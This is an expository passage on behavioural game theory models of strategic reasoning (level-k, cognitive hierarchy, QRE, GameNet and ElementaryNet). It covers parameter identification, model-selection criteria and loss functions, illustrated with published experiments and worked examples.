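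Gill and Rosokha measure each distance as a proportional loss of payoff, after rescaling payoffs to run from 0 to 1. A choice within 0.1 of a best response therefore loses at most 10% of the expected payoff on that scale. For beliefs, they measure the loss in the reward for accuracy.

When the error tolerance η is close to zero, hardly anyone fits either level. As η rises, more people fit one of them, but eventually many fit both. Gill and Rosokha choose the η that maximises the share of people who fit exactly one level, and call it the balance-optimal error tolerance. In a second classification, they lower η for the people who fit both until each person's beliefs fit only one level.

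| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-optimal η | 0.113 | 0.118 |
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |
| Level 1 after reassigning "both" | 41.6% | 28.9% |
| Level 2 after reassigning "both" | 27.7% | 37.1% |

Even when beliefs and strategies were used together, only 35% of students in the first game fitted exactly one level. In that game, level 2 was more common before the ambiguous third were reassigned, and level 1 was more common afterwards.

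The shift towards level 2 between the first and last games appears under both classifications. Among students who fitted exactly one level, the probability of being at level 2 was 22 percentage points higher in the last game, and 9 points higher for each additional standard deviation on a test of abstract reasoning. But by the last game students had watched 24 opponents play, so those who expected constant defection may have been remembering what they had seen rather than working out what a level-1 player would do.

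The tolerance rule is also limited, because it would find an η at which the two levels are easiest to tell apart even if nobody reasoned in levels. Uniform beliefs are ambiguous too. In the first game, the largest group of students, 56 of them, had beliefs close to 10% on every strategy. Some may have thought, as level 1 does, that the other players choose at random. Other students may have had no idea what to expect, like the players Halevy and colleagues describe.

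### A level 0 that can reason

Richer level-0 rules, such as the mixture of simple preferences that Chui and colleagues used to infer payoffs, can make a model more accurate. But the analyst needs to restrict them, because an unrestricted level-0 rule could fit any data perfectly by copying the observed frequencies and assigning every player to level 0.

GameNet, which Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown introduced in 2016, is a neural network that learns its level-0 rule from data. One set of layers turns the payoff tables into a level-0 prediction, and further layers add steps of strategic reasoning. D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that the level-0 layers can already reason strategically. They gave explicit settings for three layers that predict the opponent's action and respond to it:

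1. Find the highest payoff that the opponent could get from each of their actions.
2. Mark the action with the highest of these, which is the one an optimistic opponent would choose.
3. Keep the player's own payoffs against that action and discard the rest.
4. Apply the logit formula to what remains.

In the running game, the opponent's highest possible payoff is 100, which comes from playing T. The best response to T is M, so a "level-0" player with these settings almost always chooses M, just as an ordinary level-2 player would. A level-1 player in the same model would respond to someone who had already reasoned about them. The fitted shares of the levels would then be weak evidence of how many steps of reasoning people take.

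D'Eon and colleagues therefore built ElementaryNet, which restricts the information available to level 0. For each cell of the payoff table, it combines the two players' payoffs into one number, such as their sum or difference. A network of any complexity can then process the resulting table. The model does this separately for several combinations and averages only the final predictions, so no single network can recover the two players' separate payoffs.

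The proof relies on this loss of information. A strategic player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's action, and their own payoffs to respond to it. If the single number is the sum of the two payoffs, a cell that pays the player 10 and the opponent 50 looks the same as one that pays 50 and 10. Any weighted sum that uses both payoffs hides similar differences, which can be arbitrarily large. A weighted sum that uses only one player's payoffs leaves out the other player's entirely.

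ElementaryNet's level 0 therefore cannot be a quantal response to any prediction that accounts for the opponent's incentives. Formally, such a prediction must make an action the opponent's most likely choice whenever that action beats all the others by a large enough margin. A mixture of such networks either ignores the opponent's payoffs or gives some very bad actions at least a minimum probability, however low their payoffs.

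The restriction still permits level-1 behaviour as defined in the standard model. A player who averages their own payoffs over the opponent's actions and responds to those averages uses only their own payoffs. ElementaryNet can learn this rule as its level 0. Its level 1 may then correspond to level 2 in a model with a uniform level 0, so level numbers are not comparable across the two models.

D'Eon and colleagues compared the networks on 26,553 choices in 366 games from 12 studies, splitting the games into training and test sets 250 times. Without strategic layers, GameNet predicted about as well as a five-parameter cognitive hierarchy model with a richer level-0 rule, while ElementaryNet did worse than a two-parameter cognitive hierarchy model with a uniform level 0. Adding one strategic level greatly improved ElementaryNet, which then predicted about as well as GameNet.

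GameNet's level-0 layers therefore probably captured some strategic reasoning. Predictive accuracy alone would not have revealed this, because the two complete models were equally accurate. Adding a second or third strategic level to ElementaryNet made its predictions substantially worse, possibly because the larger models overfitted the training games. One strategic level may also have been enough because the learned level 0 could already do what level 1 does in the standard model.

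### Does a level carry over to other games?

A level estimated in one game usefully describes a person only if it helps predict that person's choices in another. Georganas and colleagues tested this with 116 students, who played four undercutting games and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games without feedback. In an undercutting game, players choose whole numbers and usually win by choosing one less than their opponent. In the first version, level-1, level-2 and level-3 players choose 4, 3 and 2 respectively, and the equilibrium choice is 1.

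| Games compared | Same level in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games and all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels were fairly stable among the undercutting games, which closely resemble one another, but did not carry over to the guessing games. With 116 students, a 95% interval around the 27.3% agreement rate runs from about 19% to 35%, which rules out agreement far above chance. Students' rankings relative to one another did not carry over either. When two students' levels differed from each other in both families, the one with the higher level in the undercutting games was slightly more likely to have the lower level in the guessing games.

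Measurement error may account for some of this. Only 14% of the guesses matched a level's prediction exactly, compared with 49% in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, so most classifications depended on the assumed form of the errors. Assuming logit errors makes level-1 classifications more likely. A level-1 player's beliefs cover the partner's whole range, so a wrong guess lowers the expected payoff less, and the formula allows larger errors. Georganas and colleagues point out that even random guesses would often be classified as level 1 for this reason. They also gave subjects shorter instructions than Costa-Gomes and Crawford did and didn't test their understanding, which may have led fewer people to reason in levels.

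People may also change level between games because they expect different things of their opponents. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023), in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control*, removed this source of variation by telling subjects that they were playing against fully rational computer players. Subjects played ring games and guessing games, and their depth of reasoning was inferred without assuming a level-0 rule. About 38% showed the same depth in both types of game, six percentage points more than if depths were independent. When subjects played against recorded human choices, the share was not significantly higher than chance.

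The gain was only six points, but the ranking of subjects was much more stable. When subjects played against the computer, a pair kept their order more than three times as often as they reversed it. Chen and colleagues report that Cerigioni and colleagues, who did not control beliefs in this way, had found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's depths of reasoning in ring games and in Nagel's guessing game.

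Wang and colleagues suspected that wrong level-0 rules were hiding some stability. In their two main games, students' choices had a correlation of −0.02, while the levels research assistants inferred from messages had a correlation of 0.26 or 0.27, depending on how generously they read the messages. Neither positive correlation was significant at the 5% level, and both excluded students whose messages were too vague to classify.

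A person's depth of reasoning may vary systematically rather than at random. *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (Alaoui and Penta, 2014) assumes that people weigh the cognitive cost of another step of reasoning against its benefit, which depends on the payoffs. The same person may then reason further when more money is at stake, even though the cognitive cost of each step stays the same for that person. To estimate that cost, an analyst has to vary the stakes and the opponents and measure how each person's depth responds.

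## Checking models with many free parameters

A richer level-0 rule or a separate precision for each level can improve a model, but each adds another parameter to estimate. The simplest check is to compare the number of parameters with the number of independent choice frequencies in the data. A single symmetric game with three actions gives only two such frequencies, too few to identify the five parameters of quantal level-k. Three such games give six, but these may still be too few because the equations must also be independent, as in Liao and colleagues' condition for unknown payoffs.

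The level-k model with uniform errors fails this condition however many three-action games people play. Suppose 20% of players are at level 0 and 40% are at level 1 with an error rate of 10%. Reclassifying the level-0 players as level 1 and raising the level-1 error rate to 29% gives exactly the same choice frequencies in every three-action game where level 1 has a single best response. Records of individual players can separate the two cases, because a level-0 player picks level 1's action in a third of games, while a level-1 player with a 10% error rate picks it in 90%.

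Quantal level-k avoids this overlap because its players make an error less often when it loses them more payoff, but it has others. If nobody is at level 2, the parameters $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_{1(2)}$ have no effect on the predictions. If level-2 players think level-1 players choose at random, they behave like level-1 players with a different precision. To find such overlaps, the analyst can raise each parameter slightly and compute how every predicted frequency changes. If changing other parameters has the same effect, the data cannot distinguish that parameter from the others near those values.

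### Flat and ridged likelihoods

A likelihood is flat in a parameter if changing that parameter barely affects the fit. It has a ridge if changing one parameter alone makes the fit worse, but changing a second parameter with it can offset the loss. Ridges are harder to notice because each parameter seems to matter when the analyst varies it separately.

Suppose 20% of the players in the running game are at level 0 and the rest are quantal level-1 players with λ = 0.1. A larger level-0 share and a lower λ both make choices noisier, so either can account for noise caused by the other. The table shows the λ that fits best at each assumed level-0 share.

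| Level-0 share | Best-fitting λ | T | M | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.059 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 0.073 | 48.0% | 42.9% | 9.1% |
| 20% (true) | 0.100 | 48.6% | 42.2% | 9.2% |
| 25% | 0.128 | 49.2% | 41.3% | 9.5% |

With 500 players, the log-likelihoods of these four rows would typically differ by only about 0.1. Ruling out a level-0 share of zero by the usual cut-off of 1.92 would take about 8,700 players. Adding a second game would reduce this to about 130 players in each game, if one of the second game's two actions pays 60 points less than the other whatever the opponent does. Level-1 players with λ = 0.1 almost never choose that action, but level-0 players choose it half the time.

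### Four checks

**Parameter recovery.** The simulations used earlier to choose a sample size also show whether estimation recovers the true parameter values. The analyst should also check how the errors in different parameters are correlated. In the example above, simulated estimates of the level-0 share and λ would tend to be both too high or both too low.

*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) describes a parameter-recovery check on a planned experiment, with 50 simulated subjects and seven parameters. Recovery depends on the amount of data. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a psychology paper, the correlation between true and estimated values was above 0.97 for all six parameters with 25,000 trials per participant, but fell to 0.85 for one parameter with 200 trials. A high correlation does not rule out bias, since estimates that are always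 double the true values correlate with them perfectly. The analyst should therefore report the size of the errors too.

Successful recovery shows that the method works if the model is true. It cannot show that real players follow the model.

Searches from many random starting points help to find the highest peak of the likelihood and to diagnose estimation problems. If the searches end at different likelihoods, some have stopped at lower peaks or failed to converge. If they end at the same likelihood with different parameter values, the data probably do not identify those parameters.

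**Likelihood profiles.** To profile a parameter, the analyst fixes it at a series of values and re-estimates all the others at each value. The table above is a profile of the level-0 share. If the analyst instead held λ at 0.1 and lowered the share from 20% to zero, the log-likelihood for 500 players would fall by about 20. This would make the share seem precisely estimated, but re-estimating λ removes almost all of the drop.

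**Posterior and prior.** In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior for an unidentified parameter may look much like its prior. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) measures the difference by posterior contraction, which *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) defines as

$$1-\frac{\text{posterior variance}}{\text{prior variance}}$$

A contraction near 0 means that the data added little, and one near 1 means that they greatly narrowed the range of plausible values. Because the measure uses variances, a contraction of 0.75 means that the posterior standard deviation is still half the prior one. A posterior can also be narrow and wrong, so the workflow paper simulated 1,000 data sets and plotted contraction against the distance between the posterior mean and the true value, measured in posterior standard deviations.

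### Ten data sets and five models

Wright and Leyton-Brown used several of these checks in their 2017 study of behaviour in unfamiliar games. They combined ten published data sets, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games, and converted all payoffs to expected US cents so λ had the same units throughout. Each player had three actions in 108 of the games.

One study compared QRE, level-k, Poisson cognitive hierarchy, quantal level-k and noisy introspection, a model in which each further step of reasoning about the opponent is noisier than the last. The researchers divided the games into ten parts and scored each model's predictions on each part after fitting it to the other nine. They repeated this with nine other random divisions. They kept all the choices from a game in the same part, so each model was always tested on games it had not been fitted to.

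Quantal level-k predicted best on the pooled data and was best or close to best on most of the individual data sets. On an average tenth of the pooled data, it made the observed choices about 10<sup>109</sup> times as likely as random choice did, compared with about 10<sup>90</sup> for the Poisson cognitive hierarchy. A tenth of the data contains almost 1,400 choices, so the first figure amounts to a probability about 20% higher per choice than under random choice. Neither QRE nor the pure level models consistently beat the other, which suggests that the tendency to make costly mistakes less often and shallow reasoning are separate features of behaviour.

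### Good predictions from odd parameters

Wright and Leyton-Brown then estimated the full posterior distribution of quantal level-k's parameters. They had already done this in *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models* (2012) with nine of the ten data sets, taking 400 choices from each. The middle column shows the values from that earlier paper, which differ from the later results.

| | 2012 (3,600 choices) | 2017 (13,863 choices) |
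|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | more players at level 2 | 42% and 26% |
| Precision of level 1, $\lambda_1$ | 3.1 | 0.16 |
| Precision of level 2, $\lambda_2$ | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Level 1's precision as level 2 sees it, $\lambda_{1(2)}$ | 0.023 to 0.034 | 0.05 |
| Mean τ of the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, 99% interval | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.70 to 0.76 |

Taken literally, the 2012 values imply that level-1 players respond to payoffs 17 times as strongly as the supposedly more sophisticated level-2 players. In the larger data set, level-2 players are more precise and less common than level-1 players. A psychological explanation of the 2012 ordering would therefore have explained a pattern that disappeared with more data. The 2012 posteriors were jagged and had several peaks, which was a warning that the values might not be stable.

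Two findings did survive. The share of level-0 players was large, at 32% in 2017 with a 95% interval from 29% to 35%, and level-2 players seem to underestimate level 1's precision badly. The underestimate could be a real mistake, since predicting someone else's reasoning is hard. But the low $\lambda_{1(2)}$ could also reflect a belief that some opponents are at level 0, as in Stahl and Wilson's looser interpretation.

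The 2017 values suggest that level-2 players' belief about level-1 players can fairly closely approximate a belief that others are a mixture of levels 0 and 1. When one of two actions pays 20 cents more, level-1 players choose it 96% of the time, but level-2 players expect them to choose it only 73% of the time. A mixture of levels 0 and 1 in their estimated proportions would choose it 76% of the time.

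A sampling failure probably does not explain the odd values in 2017. When Wright and Leyton-Brown simulated data from quantal level-k with known parameters, the 95% intervals contained the true value in at least 93 of 100 repetitions for every parameter. The ordinary level-k model, however, cannot separate level-0 players from uniform errors, so its 95% interval for the level-0 share ran from 1% to 42%. A flat prior over the three shares gives an interval from 1% to 84%, so nearly 14,000 choices lowered only the upper end. The contraction is still roughly 0.8, so that measure can be high even when a parameter is poorly identified.

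### The Poisson mean

Camerer and colleagues suggested τ = 1.5 as a reasonable guess, and later papers often cited it as an established finding. Both intervals in the table exclude this value for the pooled data. The 2017 article's introduction repeats the interval from 0.51 to 0.59, but its analysis gives 0.70 to 0.76.

The two 99% intervals do not overlap, even though nine of the ten data sets are the same. The 2012 analysis gave every data set equal weight, but in the 2017 analysis two large data sets supplied 43% of the choices. Each interval measures the uncertainty about τ in one pool of data, calculated as if choices by the same person were independent. Neither interval measures how much τ varies between populations or kinds of game. The median was 1.43 in one of the original data sets and 0.22 in the four games with more than five actions, so an analyst with a new experiment should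 estimate τ again.

The meaning of τ also depends on the rest of the model. In the Poisson cognitive hierarchy, level-0 players are the only source of noise, so frequent mistakes lower the estimate of τ. An estimate of 0.55 puts 58% of players at level 0, but some of those players may have reasoned about their opponents and then made a mistake.

### A simpler model

Wright and Leyton-Brown tested 29 variants of quantal level-k to find out which of its features were useful. The variants differed in the number of levels, whether precision could differ between levels, whether players could have wrong beliefs about precision, and whether players think about only the level below or about all lower levels, as in a cognitive hierarchy.

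The 2017 article recommends the Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy model. Levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ, level 0 chooses uniformly, and everyone else responds quantally, with the same λ, to the actual mixture of lower levels. The median estimates of its two parameters are τ = 1.12 and, with payoffs in cents, λ = 0.20. The article's introduction also gives the model two parameters but later refers to an unnamed new three-parameter model; the results and conclusions confirm that the recommended model has two. When players above level 0 can also make mistakes, the estimated level-0 share is 33%.

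The table shows each model's average improvement over random choice on a tenth of the data, in powers of ten. The totals are higher in 2017 because each tenth then contained almost four times as many choices.

| Model | Parameters | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 29.2 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy, free shares for levels 0 to 3 | 4 | 29.5 | 110.4 |
| Poisson quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 27.7 | 110.5 |

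In 2012 the two-parameter model predicted worse than quantal level-k, and Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended the four-parameter version instead. In 2017 the two-parameter model predicted significantly better than quantal level-k, by about 0.3% per choice. The four-parameter version beat quantal level-k both times, so the evidence for cognitive hierarchy beliefs is stronger than the evidence for the Poisson distribution. Some models with seven or more parameters scored higher still in 2017, at about 113, but their scores varied more between random divisions of the data.

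The variants also test whether the estimate of $\lambda_{1(2)}$ is low only because players hold cognitive hierarchy beliefs, meaning that they think about all lower levels. If so, allowing wrong beliefs about precision should improve the fit much less in models that already include cognitive hierarchy beliefs. With two strategic levels and one λ for everyone, the gain from allowing wrong beliefs shrank as expected for 2012, from 2.5 powers of ten to 0.5, but for 2017 it shrank only from 3.1 to 2.8. Cognitive hierarchy beliefs are therefore at best part of the explanation, and players may actually misjudge how noisy others are.

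### What an implausible value means

If a third of players chose uniformly at random, every action in a three-action game would receive at least 11% of choices. In the running game, only 4% of people chose B, so the level-0 share can be at most 12%. In any game, this upper limit is the frequency of the rarest action multiplied by the number of actions. A pooled estimate well above the limit in many games suggests that "level 0" includes behaviour the model does not explain.

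Results from changing the level-0 rule support this reading. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, replaced uniform choice with mixtures of simple preferences, such as for fair outcomes or high maximum payoffs. The estimated level-0 share rose from 32% under uniform choice to 37% with four such features and 58% with eight. The share was above 70% in D'Eon and colleagues' ElementaryNet, which learns the level-0 rule. Predictions improved as the rule became richer, but the level-0 group came to include people who respond to payoffs in fairly sophisticated ways, so the estimate does not mean that 70% of people play without thinking.

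The data did not identify the weight on one of the eight features. Its posterior was flat, which could have meant either that the feature was useless or that another one could replace it. Scatter plots of pairs of weights showed no ridge for this feature, and the model predicted equally well without it.

An analyst who only wants to predict choices in similar games can use a model with implausible parameter values if it has predicted held-out games well. The values matter when the analyst interprets them or changes something they are supposed to describe. For example, if a low λ reflects unmodelled level-0 players, raising the stakes may not reduce errors as the model predicts. Independent evidence about the same quantity is the best safeguard. Wright and Leyton-Brown cite an experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski that estimated the level-0 share at 37% from choices and between 20% and 42%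 from the strategies subjects described. This makes substantial non-strategic play more believable, although the evidence comes from a single game.

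## Scoring and selecting among rival models

A model with more parameters fits the data at least as well as a restricted version of itself, so comparing raw likelihoods favours flexible models. Analysts correct for this by subtracting a penalty for each parameter, or by scoring each model on choices they did not use to fit it.

The two usual penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with *r* parameters, a maximum likelihood of *L* and *n* choices, Healy and Park write them as

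$$\text{AIC}=\ln L-r,\qquad \text{BIC}=\ln L-\frac{\ln n}{2}\,r$$

and select the model with the highest value. (Most software multiplies both by −2, so the lowest value wins.) AIC estimates how far a model is from the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. BIC approximates the posterior probability that the model is true. With 12 choices, AIC subtracts 1 for each parameter and BIC subtracts 1.24.

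In cross-validation, the analyst fits the model to some of the games and computes the log-likelihood of the choices in the others, with no explicit penalty. Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out each game in turn, while the two-fold version fits the model to a random half of the games and scores it on the other half.

### One player in twelve games

Suppose a player makes the level-2 choice in 10 of 12 games with three actions each. The analyst fits a level-k model with two parameters, the level and an error rate ε, with errors split evenly between the other two actions. The best fit is level 2 with ε = 1/6, which gives a log-likelihood of 10 ln(5/6) + 2 ln(1/12), or −6.79. Suppose QRE, with λ as its only parameter, has a maximum log-likelihood of −7.90.

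| | Level-k | QRE |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 1 |
| Log-likelihood | −6.79 | −7.90 |
| AIC | −8.79 | −8.90 |
| BIC | −9.28 | −9.14 |

AIC selects level-k and BIC selects QRE. Neither result is strong evidence, since the BIC difference of 0.14 corresponds to odds of only about 1.15 to 1.

For leave-one-out, the analyst re-estimates ε twelve times, leaving out one choice each time. If the held-out choice is one of the ten that match level 2, the other eleven include two errors, so ε is 2/11 and the held-out choice has probability 9/11. If the held-out choice is one of the two errors, ε is 1/11 and the probability is 1/22. The twelve log-likelihoods sum to −8.19, so the implicit penalty is 1.40 for the two parameters together.

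Suppose the player departs from level 2 only once. The ordinary log-likelihood rises to −4.14. But when the analyst holds out the game with the error, the other eleven choices all match level 2, so the estimated ε is zero and the model gives the held-out choice a probability of zero. The total score is then minus infinity, worse than the −13.18 for uniform random choice, even though level 2 matches eleven of the twelve choices.

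When the analyst fits one model to many people, *n* in BIC can be the number of choices or the number of players. If 50 people play 12 games each, the penalty per parameter is 3.2 with *n* = 600 choices but 2.0 with *n* = 50 players. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the analyst should report whether BIC selects a different model under the two values of *n*.

### Seven models and 21,000 simulated players

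Healy and Park tested how often these criteria select the model that generated the data. They simulated 3,000 players from each of seven models, with parameters drawn at random for each player. Every player made one choice in each of twelve symmetric 3×3 games adapted from Stahl and Wilson, including the running game. Healy and Park then fitted all seven models to each player's twelve choices and recorded which model each criterion selected.

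Four of the models are versions of level-k and the Poisson cognitive hierarchy with a share ε of logit choices. A logit choice can be the best response in the "double" versions but not in the "single" versions. The other three models are quantal level-k, QRE and hierarchical quantal response, in which players at every level share one λ and correctly anticipate the noise of the level below.

| Model that generated the data | Parameters | Leave-one-out: won alone | Leave-one-out: tied | BIC: won alone | AIC: won alone |
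|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, double | 3 | 1% | 93% | 1% | 1% |
| Level-k, single | 3 | 45% | 23% | 58% | 59% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, double | 4 | 4% | 71% | 12% | 14% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, single | 4 | 15% | 21% | 31% | 36% |
| Quantal level-k | 4 | 2% | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 2 | 2% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| QRE | 1 | 19% | 0% | 94% | 92% |

On average, the true model was the sole winner for 13% of players under leave-one-out, 15% under two-fold cross-validation, 42% under BIC and 43% under AIC. Healy and Park report averages of 25% to 45% in their text. Their averages for leave-one-out, BIC and AIC match the figures in their appendix that split credit for ties equally among the winners. Choosing a model at random would be right 14% of the time.

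Ties are common because all six level-based models perfectly fit a level-2 player who makes no errors. BIC and AIC break ties in favour of the model with the fewest parameters, whether or not it is the true one. BIC picked hierarchical quantal response for 95% of players when double-counting level-k generated the data, and for 89% when quantal level-k did. If the seven models were equally common in a population, hierarchical quantal response would have generated only about 24% of the players for whom BIC selected it, compared with about 76% for QRE.

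Healy and Park divided all payoffs by 100 to make choices noisier, which should reveal differences in how the models treat noise. This reduced the ties, but the true model's average share of sole wins rose only to 14% under leave-one-out and fell to 31% under BIC.

### Two models at a time

Comparing only two dissimilar models worked much better. The table shows how often each criterion selected the true model in comparisons of QRE with one rival.

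| Rival to QRE | Rival true, leave-one-out | Rival true, BIC | QRE true, leave-one-out | QRE true, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k, double | 95% | 98% | 24% | 99% |
| Level-k, single | 76% | 93% | 49% | 98% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, double | 78% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Cognitive hierarchy, single | 46% | 77% | 97% | 98% |
| Quantal level-k | 89% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Hierarchical quantal response | 90% | 94% | 93% | 97% |

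The 46% for the single-counting cognitive hierarchy is mostly due to infinite penalties, which account for 84% of its losses. The free parameter τ lets the model match more patterns of best responses, so it is more likely to fit eleven choices without error and then fail on the twelfth. The penalty is also infinite if a player never chooses the best response in the training games but does so in the held-out game, because the estimated ε is then 1 and a best response has a probability of zero. For the other level-based models, infinite penalties account for between 53% and 92% of the losses.

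QRE loses to level-k for another reason. Six of the games have a pure-strategy equilibrium, which simulated QRE players nearly always chose. Healy and Park's level-k models include a Nash type that makes the same prediction. The other six games have a mixed equilibrium, and players sometimes chose an action that the mixture seldom uses. A lower λ makes such choices more likely, but it also predicts mistakes in the first six games that the players rarely made. Double-counting level-k avoids this trade-off. With a high λ, its logit choices are almost always correct in the pure-strategy games. In the mixed games, every action is equally good against equilibrium play, so the logit choices move the prediction towards one third for each action.

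When models were compared on raw likelihood, double-counting level-k beat QRE for 60% of the simulated players that QRE had generated. The BIC penalty reduced this to less than 2%. BIC was less suited to simulated guessing games with hundreds of possible choices, where it identified quantal level-k against QRE for 66% of players, compared with 76% for leave-one-out cross-validation. Overfitting is harder when players have hundreds of actions, so a smaller penalty may be appropriate, but neither BIC nor AIC accounts for the number of actions.

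### Better games and fewer games

Healy and Park also drew 1,000 random games and, for each problematic pair of models, kept the twelve in which the models' average predictions differed most. Leave-one-out then identified the single-counting cognitive hierarchy for 75% of players, up from 46%. QRE's success against the two level-k models rose to only 52%. Having players repeat the single best game twelve times gave similar results.

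Selection under BIC became less accurate with fewer games, as expected. Leave-one-out, however, correctly favoured QRE over the level-k models more often with four games than with twelve. With so few games, level-k often fits the training choices perfectly, and 73% of QRE's wins over the double-counting version came from an infinite penalty on level-k. Because leave-one-out became less accurate as games were added, its success with four games is not a sign that it was selecting QRE for the right reason.

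An analyst could prevent infinite penalties by requiring, for example, that ε be at least 0.1 and λ at most 10. Healy and Park reject this because the limits are arbitrary, may handicap one model more than another, and would misdescribe people who follow a rule exactly. Fitting all players together also makes infinite penalties rarer, since other people's errors keep the estimated ε above zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown pooled players in this way in their comparison on ten data sets, but the results describe the population rather than each person.

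Healy and Park mainly advise simulating the planned comparison before running it, with the same games, models and criterion. If the criterion rarely selects the true model in the simulation, its choice of a model in the real data is weak evidence for that model. Their own simulation always includes a true model, and the grid of parameter values used for estimation contains the true values. They expect real comparisons to be harder. When every model is wrong, the analyst must first decide what makes one better than another.

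### Likelihood or squared error

d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, approach that question by stating conditions that any measure of error, or loss function, should meet. They consider a game that many people have played, and compare a model's predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies. They propose five axioms:

- If one prediction is at least as close as another to the observed frequency of every action, and closer for at least one, its loss must be lower.
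- The same must hold on average over possible samples when the comparison is with the true frequencies.
- The loss must depend only on the observed frequencies, not on the number or order of the observations.
- If the data move closer to a fixed prediction in the same sense, the loss must fall.
- A prediction that matches the observed frequencies exactly must have a loss of zero.

Log-likelihood violates all five. For example, suppose a model predicts 60% for one action and 40% for the other. If six of ten people choose the first action, the prediction matches the data exactly and the log-likelihood is −6.7. If nine of ten choose it, the prediction is poor, but the log-likelihood is higher, at −5.5. Doubling the sample while keeping the frequencies the same also doubles the log-likelihood.

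Kullback–Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies removes these two problems, but it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an action that someone chose. If the observed frequencies are 1%, 19% and 80%, a prediction of 0%, 20% and 80% scores no better than one of 0%, 100% and 0%.

d'Eon and colleagues recommend squared error, the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed frequencies. It satisfies all five axioms, but so does a whole family of other measures, and they choose squared error from that family because researchers already use it. Error rates, mean absolute error and the Brier score, which averages the squared error over individual choices, each violate at least one axiom.

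Much of the case against likelihood disappears when every action has a positive predicted probability. On a given data set, log-likelihood and Kullback–Leibler divergence rank models in the same order, because log-likelihood is −*n* times the divergence plus a term that depends only on the data. The proof that squared error satisfies the axioms also works for Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided that no predicted probability is zero. For noisy models such as QRE, reporting the divergence instead of the log-likelihood is therefore enough to satisfy the axioms.

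Squared error and likelihood can still rank two predictions differently when neither is closer for every action, and the axioms do not settle such cases. In the running game, people chose T, M and B 44%, 52% and 4% of the time. Squared error favours a prediction of 44%, 55.9% and 0.1% (an error of 0.003) over one of 54%, 42% and 4% (0.020). Likelihood favours the second prediction, by 8.9 log units for 100 players, because the first gives B almost no chance. Likelihood is the better guide if rare actions matter, for example because they are costly. Squared error is more suitable if only the overall frequencies matter.

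Another argument for likelihood is that, if one of the models is true, the likelihood contains all the evidence in the data about which one it is. d'Eon and colleagues accept this, but point out that simple models of behaviour are rarely exactly true. Their objections concern how researchers report a model's performance, and they see no harm in estimating parameters by maximum likelihood. Likelihood can also use each person's whole record, which squared error on pooled frequencies cannot.

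A squared error of zero is also an unrealistic target in a small sample, because even a model with exactly the right probabilities has an expected squared error of (1 − Σ*p*²)/*n*. This is about 0.011 for 50 players in the running game.

### The Selten–Chmura dispute

In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*, Selten and Chmura (2008) used squared error to compare five equilibrium concepts on the twelve games from which Noti later inferred hidden payoffs. The two players' payoffs always add up to the same total in six of the games, but not in the other six. For each group of players, Selten and Chmura measured the squared distance between the predicted and observed shares of U and L. They split the average squared distance into the variation between groups, which is the same for every theory, and the theory's own error.

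Selten and Chmura (2008) estimated one value of λ, the precision parameter in quantal response equilibrium (QRE), for all twelve games, because fitting λ separately to each game would leave QRE without a prediction for a new one. They ranked the models from best to worst as impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash equilibrium, with no significant difference between the first two.

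Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*, reanalysed the data and found errors. After the corrections, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four concepts performed about equally well.

The first game shows how much this mattered for QRE. Let *p* be the share of U and *q* the share of L. U pays the row player 11*q* − 10 more than D, and L pays the column player 1 − 11*p* more than R. On average, 8% of row players chose U and 69% of column players chose L. The 2008 article gave QRE's predictions as 7% and 88%. Those numbers solve the QRE equations when λ is about 8.7. At 1.05, the value Noti used, QRE predicts 4% and 64%, and its squared error falls from 0.037 to 0.004. QRE therefore scored worse in the original ranking because λ was badly estimated.

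Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) replied in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepting the corrections but not the conclusion that the four concepts were equally good. In their new tests, both sampling models had significantly smaller errors than QRE across all the games. Impulse balance did better than QRE only in the non-constant-sum games.

The two sides also disagreed about why impulse balance did well. Impulse balance counts losses twice. Brunner and colleagues found that the other three concepts outperformed it in earlier experiments once those concepts also included loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that this result came from a single game. In their own twelve games, adding loss aversion made both sampling models significantly worse and made no significant overall difference to QRE.

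Their broader objection is that a concept with a fitted parameter does not make a clear prediction in advance. Across the data sets in the dispute, estimates of λ ranged from 0 to 3.62. Some of that range may reflect different payoff units, but an analyst predicting behaviour in a new game still needs to choose a value. Impulse balance has no parameter to estimate, so its error in a new game is a fair test of the theory.

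### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

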